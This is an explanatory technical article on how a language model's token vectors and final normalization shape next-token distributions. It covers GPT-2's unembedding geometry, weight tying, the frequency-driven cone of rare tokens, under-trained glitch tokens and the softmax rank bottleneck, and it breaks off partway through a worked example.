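# How a language model's token vectors constrain its hidden states

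## How a hidden state becomes a next-token distribution

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, word fragments and symbols from a fixed vocabulary of V items. At each position in the text, the network holds a hidden state, a list of d numbers that its layers revise one after another. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then converts the final hidden state into V scores, one for each token. W_U has one row of d numbers per token, and the row for token t is its token vector, w_t. The score of token t is the dot product of w_t with the hidden state, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

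A language model's vocabulary usually has far more tokens than its hidden state has dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), for example, has a hidden state of d = 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens. Anything its layers compute about a text can affect the next token only through 50,257 fixed vectors in a 768-dimensional space. How much those vectors constrain the hidden states, and in what sense, depends on the details of the model's last few operations.

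### One prediction, step by step

The smallest model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) has 12 layers and accepts up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The paper gives its size as 117 million parameters, but Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* counts 124,439,808 in the released weights. The demo runs the model on the phrase "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her". A tokenizer splits the phrase into ten tokens, most of which include the space before the word, and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The last token, " her", is number 607.

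That number selects a row from the embedding matrix, W_E, a table of 50,257 rows and 768 columns. The row is the input token vector for " her". The model adds to it a second vector of 768 numbers that depends only on the position in the text, here the tenth. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at that position that layers can change only by adding to it. Each of the 12 layers adds two vectors. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other comes from a small feed-forward network that works on this position alone. The total after the twelfth layer is the final hidden state, h.

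The unembedding does not act on h directly. A final normalization comes first, which Radford and his co-authors added to the design of their earlier GPT model. In GPT-2 it is a LayerNorm:

ĥ = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the mean of the 768 entries of h, σ² is their variance, and ε is a tiny constant (0.00001) that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and the shift β are two lists of 768 numbers that the model learned in training and applies to every text alike; the sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The unembedding then gives each token its logit, the score before conversion into a probability:

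z_t = w_t · ĥ

GPT-2 adds no further per-token constant at this point. Softmax turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum:

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

A program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

### Why the nearest token need not win

Informal accounts often describe the unembedding as a search for the token vector closest to the hidden state. The formula for a dot product gives a different picture:

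w_t · ĥ = ‖w_t‖ × ‖ĥ‖ × cos θ_t

The double bars denote length, and θ_t is the angle between the two vectors. Within one prediction, ‖ĥ‖ is the same for all tokens, so the ranking depends on the length of each token vector multiplied by the cosine of its angle with the state, not on the distance between the two vectors.

An example with a vocabulary of three tokens in two dimensions shows the difference. The hidden state entering the unembedding is (1, 0.5), and we ignore normalization for now.

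| Token | Vector | Length | Cosine with state | Distance from state | Logit | Probability | Probability with state doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| car | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.45 | 2.69 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The state lies almost on top of dog and points in nearly the same direction. Yet car comes first, with the vector that is farthest away and worst aligned, because it is three times as long as the other two. Expanding the squared distance shows where the intuition fails:

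w_t · ĥ = ½ (‖w_t‖² + ‖ĥ‖² − ‖w_t − ĥ‖²)

If all token vectors had equal length, the first two terms would be the same for every token, and the token with the smallest distance would have the largest logit. When lengths differ, a larger squared length raises a token's logit. For car, the squared length (9, against 1 for each of the others) outweighs the large distance.

Doubling the state to (2, 1) doubles every logit, to 2, 2.2 and 3. The tokens keep their order, but the gaps between their logits widen, and the probability of "car" rises from 0.44 to 0.55. At ten times the original length, it would be about 0.98. As the state shrinks towards zero, all three probabilities approach one third. The direction of the vector that enters the unembedding therefore determines the order of the tokens, while its length determines how strongly the distribution favours the top one.

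The Calvin demo shows the same arithmetic on real vectors. It takes the input vector for " her" and multiplies it directly by the unembedding, skipping all twelve layers. The highest logits go to " her", " hers", " herself", "Her" and " she". With the layers skipped, a token's logit for itself is ‖w_t‖², and another token scores higher if its vector's length times the cosine between the two vectors exceeds ‖w_t‖. Each of the ten tokens in the phrase gives itself the highest logit, but according to the page, a token with a longer vector could outscore another token on that token's own input. In the list for " Alice", the character 田 comes after "Alice", " Wonderland" and " Ellen" but ahead of " Eleanor". Vector length might partly explain this, though the demo does not check.

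### What softmax discards

Add the same number c to every logit and each exponential grows by the factor exp(c), above the fraction bar and below it. The factor cancels and no probability moves. What remains is differences. The odds between two tokens a and b are

p_a / p_b = exp((w_a − w_b) · ĥ)

and the two token vectors enter only through w_a − w_b.

The length of a token vector and its cosine with the hidden state both depend on where the origin is, and the model's predictions don't determine that. Subtracting a fixed vector u from every token vector lowers every logit by the same amount, u · ĥ, so the output probabilities stay the same. With u = (0, 1.5), the toy vectors become cat (1, −1.5), dog (0.8, −0.9) and car (0, 1.5). The probabilities are still 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44, but car is now shorter than cat and has the highest cosine of the three. One could therefore attribute car's win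 to its length using the original vectors, or to its angle using the shifted ones. The same shift is possible in GPT-2, even though it also uses the token vectors as input (as explained below), because adding u to every position vector cancels the change before the first layer.

Some changes to the hidden state also leave the prediction unchanged, because they shift every logit by the same amount. Moving the toy state by (3, 1), from (1, 0.5) to (4, 1.5), raises each of the three logits by exactly 3. The state becomes nearly four times as long, but the next-token distribution stays the same.

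### A sphere inside a hyperplane

The state in the toy example could have any length, but GPT-2's final normalization restricts it. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) splits LayerNorm, without its learned scale and shift, into two geometric operations. The first subtracts the mean, which leaves a vector whose entries add up to zero, so it is perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). All such vectors form a hyperplane, a flat space with one dimension fewer than the original. The second operation divides by σ. The centred vector has length √d × σ, so its length after the division is always √d.

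Adding the same number to all 768 entries of the final hidden state, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, therefore has no effect on the prediction. The doubling that raised car to 0.55 does nothing if applied before the normalization. GPT-2 can make a prediction more confident only by turning the state towards some tokens and away from others.

Without the constant ε, the normalized states would lie on a sphere of radius √d within the hyperplane. The sphere's surface has d − 2 dimensions, or 766 in GPT-2, because centring removes one dimension and fixing the length removes another. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) gives this figure, while *Traveling Words* (2023) gives d − 1. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) shows that with ε included, the length is √d / √(1 + dε/‖h − μ‖²), which is always slightly less than √d. In GPT-2, dε is 0.00768, so typical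 states come close to √d, and a state whose centred length is 10 before scaling falls short by about 0.004%.

Because the state's length is bounded, every logit is too. Still without scale and shift, no logit can exceed √d × ‖w_t‖, the value for a state that points exactly along the token vector. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, measured an average token-vector length of 3.959 in GPT-2 small. Multiplying this by √768, or 27.713, gives a cap of about 110 for a token of average length. This limit is loose, since a token needs a lead of only ln 50,256, or about 10.8, to have half the probability when the other 50,256 tokens all share one lower logit. A cosine of 0.1 with an average-length vector already gives a logit of 11.

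The learned scale and shift alter the shape without removing the bound. Write n for the state after centring and division, before γ and β. Then

z_t = (γ ⊙ w_t) · n + w_t · β

The scale stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, or equivalently it gives each token a rescaled vector γ ⊙ w_t. The second term is a fixed bonus for each token that does not depend on the text. Molina added this bonus to the length of each rescaled vector and sorted GPT-2's vocabulary by the sum. The top five were "the", the comma, "and", "a" and "in", all very common in English. So part of GPT-2's tendency to predict frequent tokens comes from the shift. The scale also tilts the hyperplane. Riechers shows that, if no γ is zero, every output of the normalization minus β is perpendicular to the vector with entries 1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d, so ĥ never varies along that direction.

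Many later models, including Llama, use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean, so the normalized vectors lie on a sphere in the full d-dimensional space and are not confined to a hyperplane.

This geometry can be seen in the outputs of large trained models. The unembedding stretches and rotates the normalized states, so a model's logits must lie on a specific ellipsoid in the space of all logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, collected log-probabilities from four open models (Olmo 2 7B, a Llama 3.1 model, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss), undid each candidate model's matrix, scale and shift, and measured how far the result lay from a sphere. The result was always closest to a sphere, by several orders of magnitude, when the candidate was the model that had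 produced the output. The test also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last training checkpoint.

### Singular directions

How much the logits change when the hidden state moves depends on the direction of the move. In the toy example, where the rows of the unembedding matrix are the three token vectors, moving the state by one unit shifts the vector of three logits by between 1.27 and 3.06. The shift is largest along (0.06, 1.00), which is almost exactly the direction of car, and smallest along (1.00, −0.06). These two perpendicular directions are the singular directions of the matrix, and 3.06 and 1.27 are its singular values.

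Every matrix has such a set. The singular value decomposition writes W_U as a product U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are d perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_d in hidden-state space, S holds the factors s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_d, and the columns of U are perpendicular patterns of logits, one for each direction. If a state has the component c_i along v_i, then

‖W_U ĥ‖² = s₁²c₁² + s₂²c₂² + … + s_d²c_d²

For GPT-2, this sum has 768 terms. A component of the hidden state along the first direction reaches the logits at full strength, but an equally large component along the last direction reaches them much weaker if s_d is small.

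A direction with a large singular value can still have little or no effect on the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. In the toy example, the matrix amplifies the direction (3, 1) by a factor of 1.64, more than its smaller singular value, but all three logits rise by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. A small singular value does guarantee a small direct effect on the output. Subtracting the average token vector from all rows before the decomposition removes the shift that all tokens share, and the resulting top directions may differ from those of the original matrix.

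The singular values and the learned scale together set the proportions of the output ellipsoid. Finlayson and his co-authors recovered the singular values from outputs alone for a model with one million parameters and d = 64. Their estimates were slightly low, as expected from the ε that keeps states just inside the sphere. They consider recovering the values infeasible for production-size models with known methods, because the fitting time grows with the sixth power of d.

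### One table or two

GPT-2 uses the same table to supply input vectors (W_E) and to score outputs (W_U), an arrangement called tied weights. The Calvin demo compares W_E and W_U entry by entry and finds no difference. Without tied weights, GPT-2 small would need a second table of 38.6 million numbers. The shared table already accounts for 31% of its parameters.

Tying goes back to 2017, when papers by Press and Wolf and by Inan and colleagues found that it improved recurrent networks, the main kind of language model before transformers. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice through GPT-2 and BERT to a split in which smaller models tend to tie their tables and larger ones don't. Qwen3 models tie them up to 4 billion parameters and keep them separate from 8 billion. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 also keep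 separate tables, while *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as smaller models that still tie. Much of the split is explained by tying saving a larger share of a small model's parameters. In the Pythia research models, which have separate tables, the two tables hold 73.4% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model and about 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

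With tying, the model uses each token vector in two ways. When " her" is the latest token, the residual stream starts as the vector for " her" plus a position vector. The model also uses the vector for " her" to score " her" as a continuation. Since a word seldom follows itself, the layers must move the state away from its starting point. Molina traced this movement on the sentence "To kill two birds with one stone". At the position of "one", the state started near the vector for "one" and ended near the vector for "stone". He plotted the path in three dimensions, and he cautions that reducing 768 dimensions to three may have distorted the size and direction of the steps.

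*Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) points out that when a model has separate input and output token tables, the same direction may match one token in the input table and a different one in the output table.

 

In the untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model, Lopardo and his co-authors fitted the best linear map from the input table to the output table. After that mapping, a token's two vectors had an average cosine of only 0.574. The single table of a tied OLMo-1B resembled the untied output table (0.719) more than the untied input table (0.525), and the same was true of a second pair of models. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their data, so tying was not the only difference between them. Still, the result suggests that a shared table is mostly an output table that the model also uses for input.

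### Three senses of "constraint"

The unembedding matrix W_U multiplies a hidden state that the layers have already computed, so it doesn't limit where that state can point in its d dimensions. The final normalization restricts the vector that reaches W_U to an ellipsoid, and in GPT-2 to a hyperplane as well, but this restriction doesn't depend on W_U. If token vectors constrain hidden states, they must do so less directly, and the word "constrain" covers three different claims.

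The token vectors limit which outputs any hidden state could produce. In the toy vocabulary, dog's vector is 0.8 times cat's plus 0.2 times car's, so dog's logit is always the same weighted average of theirs, and no state can make dog's logit higher than both. More generally, V logits computed from d numbers cannot all vary independently when d is much smaller than V. These limits can be proved from the matrix, and they apply even to states that no text produces.

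The token vectors also determine how a change to the normalized state affects the output. Adding a small vector u to that state changes the logit of each token t by w_t · u. This change depends only on u and the token vectors, so the same u favours the same tokens in every context, and one can compute the effect from the weights without running the model. This holds only at the final step, because later layers can transform a vector added at an earlier layer.

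The unembedding matrix influences where hidden states lie in practice, but it doesn't rule out any direction. During training, the error signal reaches the layers through the token vectors. In a tied model, the matrix's rows are also the input embeddings, where hidden states start. Hidden states might have little or no component along a direction with a tiny singular value, or they might have large components there that the layers use for something other than the next token's logits. Finding out which requires measuring hidden states on real text, because the unembedding weights are compatible with both.

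## The arrangement of token vectors in GPT-2

GPT-2's 50,257 token vectors are part of its released weights, so anyone can examine them without running the model. They all lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, because their components along one direction all have the same sign. This direction is the first singular direction of the token-vector matrix, and it is nearly the same as the direction of the average token vector.

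### Lengths, cosines and coordinates

An offset shared by all token vectors makes unrelated tokens look alike. Suppose every token vector had length 4 and contained the same component of length 2, with the remainders perpendicular to each other. Any two tokens would then have a cosine of 4/16, or 0.25, with nothing else in common. Two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.07 of zero. A raw cosine between two GPT-2 tokens therefore partly reflects the offset. Subtracting the average vector from every token vector removes the offset's contribution without changing any prediction.

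The second and third singular directions split the vocabulary into two clusters, one of tokens that begin with a space and one of tokens that don't. Tokens with the space tend to have shorter vectors, and common tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones on average. Shorter vectors can give common tokens higher logits, because a longer vector raises the logit when its cosine with the hidden state is positive but lowers it when the cosine is negative.

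When the layers are skipped, as in the Calvin demo, a few GPT-2 tokens score lower on their own input than another token whose vector is nearly parallel but longer. Some words with a leading space score lower than the same word without it, and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which has one of the twenty longest vectors in the vocabulary, scores higher than a number of other tokens on their own input.

The individual coordinates also differ from one another, which is possible because LayerNorm scales each entry separately. In most coordinates, the tokens' entries centre near zero and have a similar spread, but in a small group they bunch together far from zero. Most of this group belongs to a cluster of coordinates that contains almost all the variation in the position vectors. Token vectors thus vary least in the coordinates where position vectors vary most, as if the coordinates were divided between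 them. The division is incomplete, since tokens still vary somewhat in those coordinates, and it doesn't explain why their average there is so far from zero.

GPT-2's token vectors are nearly perpendicular to its position vectors. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the largest cosine between any token vector and any position vector is 0.15. He also found that the position vectors have fairly stable lengths after the first 100 positions. If they all had length C and were exactly perpendicular to the token vectors, the starting state for a token with vector w_t would have length √(‖w_t‖² + C²) at every position. The first normalization would then scale a given token by the same factor wherever it appeared.

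The value of coordinate 138 in a token's vector rises with the token's frequency in OpenWebText, a public approximation of GPT-2's training text. This coordinate is small in position vectors, but many of the normalizations before the feed-forward networks amplify it strongly. A token vector's length and its component along the first singular direction also vary with frequency, though the three measures only partly agree.

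### The gradient on a token vector

Frequency leaves these marks because of how training adjusts the unembedding. At each position in the training text, the model assigns probabilities to all tokens and then incurs a loss, −log p_o, where o is the token that actually came next. In terms of the logits,

L = −z_o + log Σ_s exp(z_s)

The derivative of L with respect to z_t is p_t − y_t, where y_t is 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others. Since z_t = w_t · ĥ, the gradient on the token vector is

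∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − y_t) ĥ

Gradient descent moves each vector against its gradient. In the three-token vocabulary of the previous section, the state (1, 0.5) gave probabilities of 0.27 for cat, 0.29 for dog and 0.44 for car. If the text continues with "dog", dog's vector moves by 0.71 × (1, 0.5), cat's by −0.27 × (1, 0.5) and car's by −0.44 × (1, 0.5), all multiplied by a small step size. The observed token's vector moves in the direction of the state, and the other vectors move in the opposite direction, in proportion to the probability the model gave their tokens.

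All three movements lie along the hidden state, so with plain gradient descent and separate input and output tables, a trained token vector is its random starting value plus a weighted sum of hidden states. Hidden states therefore influence token vectors, as well as being influenced by them.

Over a whole corpus, the movement of w_t has two parts, as Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, show for a general class of models. Write f_t for the share of positions where t comes next and h̄_t for the average state at those positions. The vector moves in proportion to

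f_t h̄_t − average of (p_t ĥ) over all positions

It stops when the two terms are equal. The first term gives the table much of its meaning. In Yao and Xu's approximation of early training, this term pulls a token's output vector towards the input vectors of the tokens that tend to precede it. Tokens that follow the same words therefore acquire similar vectors. Yao and Xu trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on subsets of the Pile, a large public text collection, and found that the cosines between output vectors followed the statistics of preceding tokens, most closely for the most similar pairs. Their derivation leaves out attention, so it can't explain what a token has in common with words further back.

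The second term explains how a token's frequency affects its vector. At the start of training, GPT-2 gives every token a probability of about 1/50,257, and its layers don't yet distinguish between contexts, so h̄_t is close to the overall average state h̄. The movement is then roughly (f_t − 1/50,257) h̄. A token that makes up 1% of the text is about 500 times as frequent as the model predicts, so its vector moves towards h̄. Most tokens are rarer than 1 in 50,257, because a few common ones make up most of any text. The vectors of these rarer tokens all move away from h̄ at nearly the same speed.

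### Why rare tokens drift together

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) gave the first detailed account of this drift in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a Transformer to translate English into German and found that its token vectors lay in a narrow cone, with positive cosines between almost all pairs. Vectors from word2vec, an older method that learns from which words occur near each other, were spread all around the origin, as were the ten output vectors of a network trained to recognise handwritten digits.

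The theory starts with a token that never occurs in the training text, so training only moves its vector away from the hidden states. If some direction has a negative dot product with all the hidden states, moving the vector along it lowers the token's logit in every context, and the loss keeps falling however far the vector goes. Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the states equals zero. For example, (−1, 0) has a dot product of −1 with both of the states (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). With a third state at (−1, 0), no such direction exists.

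Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalization almost guarantees the condition, and GPT-2's final normalization shows why. Let g be the vector with entries 1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d. Riechers's result from the previous section, that ĥ − β is always perpendicular to g, means that ĥ · g equals β · g for every text. Unless that value is zero, either g or −g has a negative dot product with every state the normalization can produce. Moving a token vector along g changes only the fixed bonus the token gets from β. RMSNorm has no shift β, so in models that use it, any common direction must come from the states themselves.

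Gao and colleagues prove a weaker result for tokens that are rare but not absent. If only a small fraction ε of the text involves the token, and the loss on the rest of the text curves upwards in every direction, the best position for the token's vector is close to the best position for a token that never appears. For small ε, the bound on the squared distance between these positions shrinks in proportion to ε. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same text, so their vectors end up near each other.

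This alone does not explain why the whole cloud is off-centre. The probabilities sum to 1, and so do the y_t, so the gradients on all the token vectors add up to zero at every position. Under plain gradient descent, the prediction error would therefore never move the average token vector, because the large movements of the few common tokens would cancel the small, opposite movements of the many rare ones. Transformers are usually trained with the optimizer Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient. This enlarges the small, steady updates to rare tokens relative to the large updates to common ones, so they no longer cancel and the average can drift away from h̄.

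The offset needn't harm the model's predictions, because adding the same vector to every token vector narrows or widens the cone without changing any output. Gao and colleagues nevertheless hold that a narrow cone limits what the model can express. The crowding of rare tokens is more of a problem, because distinguishing two tokens depends on the difference between their vectors.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested both parts of this explanation by changing how a 6-layer Transformer was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They classed 20% of the vocabulary as rare and measured how evenly the token vectors spread, with a score of 1 meaning equally in all directions. Ordinary training gave a score of 0.293. Freezing the rare vectors at their random starting values raised it to 0.739, and the score for common tokens alone rose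 from 0.426 to 0.840. The cone almost vanished, but the model's overall predictions did not improve. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, was 20.78, compared with 20.77 after ordinary training.

They then separated the pushes on rare vectors by source. Blocking only those from states where another rare token came next left the cone in place, with a score of 0.317, so the pushes that caused it came from states where a non-rare token came next. Weakening the harmful pushes in proportion to each token's rarity reduced perplexity on rare tokens from 438.67 to 75.39, again without changing total perplexity, and the model used 345 different rare tokens in its generated text instead of 91. The crowding therefore harms the model's use of rare tokens, which are too infrequent to affect total perplexity.

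Gao and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy, a penalty on the average cosine between token vectors. It improved perplexity by 2.0 points on a small benchmark and translation scores by about one point. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, that the vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions despite the penalty. The cone also doesn't appear in every setting. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that BART, a pretrained model with an encoder and a decoder, kept the shape of its token cloud during fine-tuning. Encoder-based models of this kind still grouped tokens of similar frequency together.

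The frequency direction also appears in Llama 2 13B, a much larger model with a 5,120-dimensional hidden state and 32,000 tokens. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) computed the singular values of the model's unembedding and found one large value followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. The curves for the 7B and 70B models are similar. Cancedda states in a footnote, without a correlation figure, that a token's component along the direction with the largest singular value is highly representative of its frequency. Llama 2 has a separate input table, whose largest singular value is only twice the second.

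### Tokens the model hardly saw

The extreme cases are tokens in the vocabulary that hardly appeared in training. A tokenizer gets its vocabulary from its own text sample, so if the model trains on different text, some tokens have almost no examples. In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins found that such tokens, the best known of which is " SolidGoldMagikarp", caused strange behaviour in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some reliably made GPT-3's output vary between runs at temperature 0, a setting that should always produce the same answer.

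In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins describe finding these tokens while sorting GPT-2 and GPT-J token vectors into clusters. The same few strings appeared close to the centres of many unrelated clusters, and again among the tokens closest to the average of the whole vocabulary. The gradient may explain this. A token with no training examples receives the common push but no pull of its own, so its vector differs little from the average. Ordinary vectors have large individual components, so they can be further from the centre of their own cluster than such a token is. A vector deep inside the cloud may also belong to a token that can never rank first.

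In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used the common push on unused tokens' vectors to detect under-trained tokens. They average the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and rank the vocabulary by cosine distance from that average. For models with separate input and output tables, they rank by the length of the input vector instead. They then ask the model to repeat each of the top 2% of candidates and confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1%. In OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, the measures tracked how often a token occurred across ten orders of magnitude. Running the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, and 175 of these were in the top 2%.

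| Model | Tokenizer | Tokens confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | 49 / 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 |

The counts, from Land and Bartolo, depend on how closely a model's training text matches the text used to train its tokenizer. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer with different data and has several times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same text as its tokenizer and has very few, while OLMo uses that tokenizer with different data and has more. Although " SolidGoldMagikarp" is famous as a GPT-2 glitch token, it is among the confirmed under-trained tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

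### When the structure forms, and how widely models share it

Most of the structure appears early in training. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compares copies of two models saved throughout training, 153 of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. For each copy, Papadimitriou and Prince measured how closely the distances between word vectors matched human similarity ratings, parts of speech and verb classes. In Pythia, the match with human ratings came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of roughly 142,000 steps. The grammatical measures mostly peaked at about 15% of training. Both models have separate tables for input and output vectors, and the two sets of vectors behaved much alike. Papadimitriou and Prince knew of no large modern model with tied weights that had released its training checkpoints,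 so the timing in a model like GPT-2, which uses one table for both, remains an inference.

The vectors kept moving after that, and those of words with similar frequency rank drew steadily closer until the end of training. The pairs that converged most were rare technical nouns and their plurals. Only the 100 most common words lost all trace of their random starting arrangement. The comparison covered the 1,000 most frequent words, so even its least frequent group is common relative to the full vocabulary, and rare tokens may well retain more of their starting arrangement.

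Models that share a tokenizer often arrange their token vectors similarly. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) took the same 20,000 tokens in each model, computed the cosine between every pair of their vectors, and correlated these cosines between models. The correlations were high across the four sizes of GPT-2, despite their different dimensions, and across most of the Llama 3 family, but low for Gemma 2. In the Llama 3 models with separate input and output tables, only the output vectors were arranged like those of the other models.

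Lee and colleagues also rebuilt each token vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and found similar weights in different models. For some tokens the weights didn't agree at all, and they suspect that these tokens were under-trained and their vectors remain random. That can be true even if training moved all these vectors by the same amount in the same direction, because shifting a whole neighbourhood together doesn't change the weights, which would still depend on the vectors' random starting values.

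This similarity lets researchers transfer steering vectors between models. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, for instance to make it less toxic. Lee and colleagues' method, Emb2Emb, uses least squares on 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's output vectors to another's, then applies that map to the steering vector. Transferred vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model, in most cases with effects similar to those of its own vectors. Vectors transferred between GPT-2 sizes usually reduced toxic output about as well as the original vectors did. The map was fitted without any hidden states, yet it worked on directions from intermediate layers. This is evidence that the layers use directions related to the token vectors well before the unembedding, though it doesn't show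 that hidden states are confined to such directions.

Researchers disagree about whether the cloud forms a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Lee and colleagues suggest that it approximately does. For each token, they counted how many perpendicular directions account for 95% of the variation among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 Medium, where vectors have 1,024 entries, the counts for the sampled tokens ranged from 508 for "56", surrounded by other numbers, to 635 for the fragment "oit". The count for random points was 611. Tokens with more coherent neighbours had lower counts, but even 508 is only 17% below the random value, which is weak support for a low-dimensional surface. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the cloud does not form such a surface. Counting directions can't settle the question, because a neighbourhood can occupy few dimensions and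 still have corners, branches or isolated points.

### What tying changes

With separate tables, a token's input vector receives a gradient only when the token appears in the input text, while its output vector receives one at every position. An unseen token's input vector therefore stays near its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks all parameters. This is why Land and Bartolo can use the input vector's length as a warning sign. In a tied model, the same vector serves as input and output, so even an unseen token's vector receives the output gradients. If someone then types the token, the residual stream starts from a vector that training shaped only to keep the token from being predicted, and that no layer has learned to process.

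For ordinary tokens, tying mixes two kinds of information. According to Yao and Xu's analysis, a separate input vector reflects which tokens tend to follow the token, and a separate output vector reflects which tend to precede it. To estimate the geometry of Qwen2.5-3B, a tied model, they added the two sets of statistics. The estimate reproduced the model's main blocks of similar tokens, including the ordering of the digits 0 to 9.

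Gao and colleagues observed the cone in tied models, but the output gradient is the same with or without tying. Llama 2's separate unembedding also has a frequency direction, and Llama 3's output tables agree with each other. GPT-2's token vectors are therefore a better guide to the output tables of untied models than to their input tables.

Small recent models such as Gemma 3 and the smaller Qwen3 versions tie their tables, and so do some large ones. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 ties them, and Land and Bartolo list Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command R+ as tied.

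## The rank limit on next-token distributions

Each token vector has only d entries, whatever values training gives them. GPT-2 small computes 50,257 probabilities for every text from a hidden state of only 768 numbers. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai et al., 2017) proved that such a model can't match a language exactly if the language's probabilities vary between contexts in too many independent ways. The paper is about recurrent networks, but its proof uses only the last step of the computation, so it covers transformers too.

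### The proof

Take N contexts and write the normalized final hidden state of each as one row of a matrix H, with N rows and d columns. Multiplying H by the transposed unembedding matrix gives all the logits at once, in a table with one row per context and one column per token:

Z = H W_Uᵀ

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To bound the rank of Z, write m_j for the j-th column of W_U, a list of V numbers with one entry per token. The row of logits for a context with state ĥ is then

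z = ĥ₁m₁ + ĥ₂m₂ + … + ĥ_d m_d

Contexts have different weights ĥ₁, …, ĥ_d but share the same d lists, so Z has rank at most d, even if N is in the billions.

Softmax can raise the limit by one. The logarithm of a probability is the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the same for every token in a given context. With **1** for a list of V ones,

log p = ĥ₁m₁ + … + ĥ_d m_d − (log Σ_s exp(z_s)) **1**

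Every row of log-probabilities is thus a weighted sum of d + 1 fixed lists, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1. This compact version of the argument comes from *Sigsoftmax* (Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2018). If some direction in hidden-state space raises all logits equally, as (3, 1) does in the three-token vocabulary of the first section, the list of ones is already a weighted sum of the m_j, and the rank is at most d.

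Let A be the table of true log-probabilities for the same contexts. If A has rank greater than d + 1, the model's table can't equal it, so the model gives at least one context the wrong distribution. More layers or training data can't fix this. This is the softmax bottleneck, which Yang and colleagues write as d < rank(A) − 1.

They also give an exact condition for a perfect match. Adding the same constant to every logit in a row doesn't change the softmax output, so the logits only have to equal A up to one constant per row. Choosing these constants well can lower the rank of A by at most one. If the network can produce any hidden state for any context, a perfect match is possible exactly when d is at least the lowest rank these constants can achieve. GPT-2's final normalization restricts its hidden states, so a large enough d doesn't guarantee a perfect match, but a smaller d still rules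 one out.

### Three tokens in one dimension

Suppose the hidden state is a single number h. The vocabulary again consists of cat, dog and car, and each token vector is now a single number too. The true probabilities in three contexts are:

| Context | cat | dog | car | ln(cat/car) | ln(dog/car) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
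| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

In any softmax model with a one-number state,

ln(p_cat / p_car) = (w_cat − w_car) h  and  ln(p_dog / p_car) = (w_dog − w_car) h

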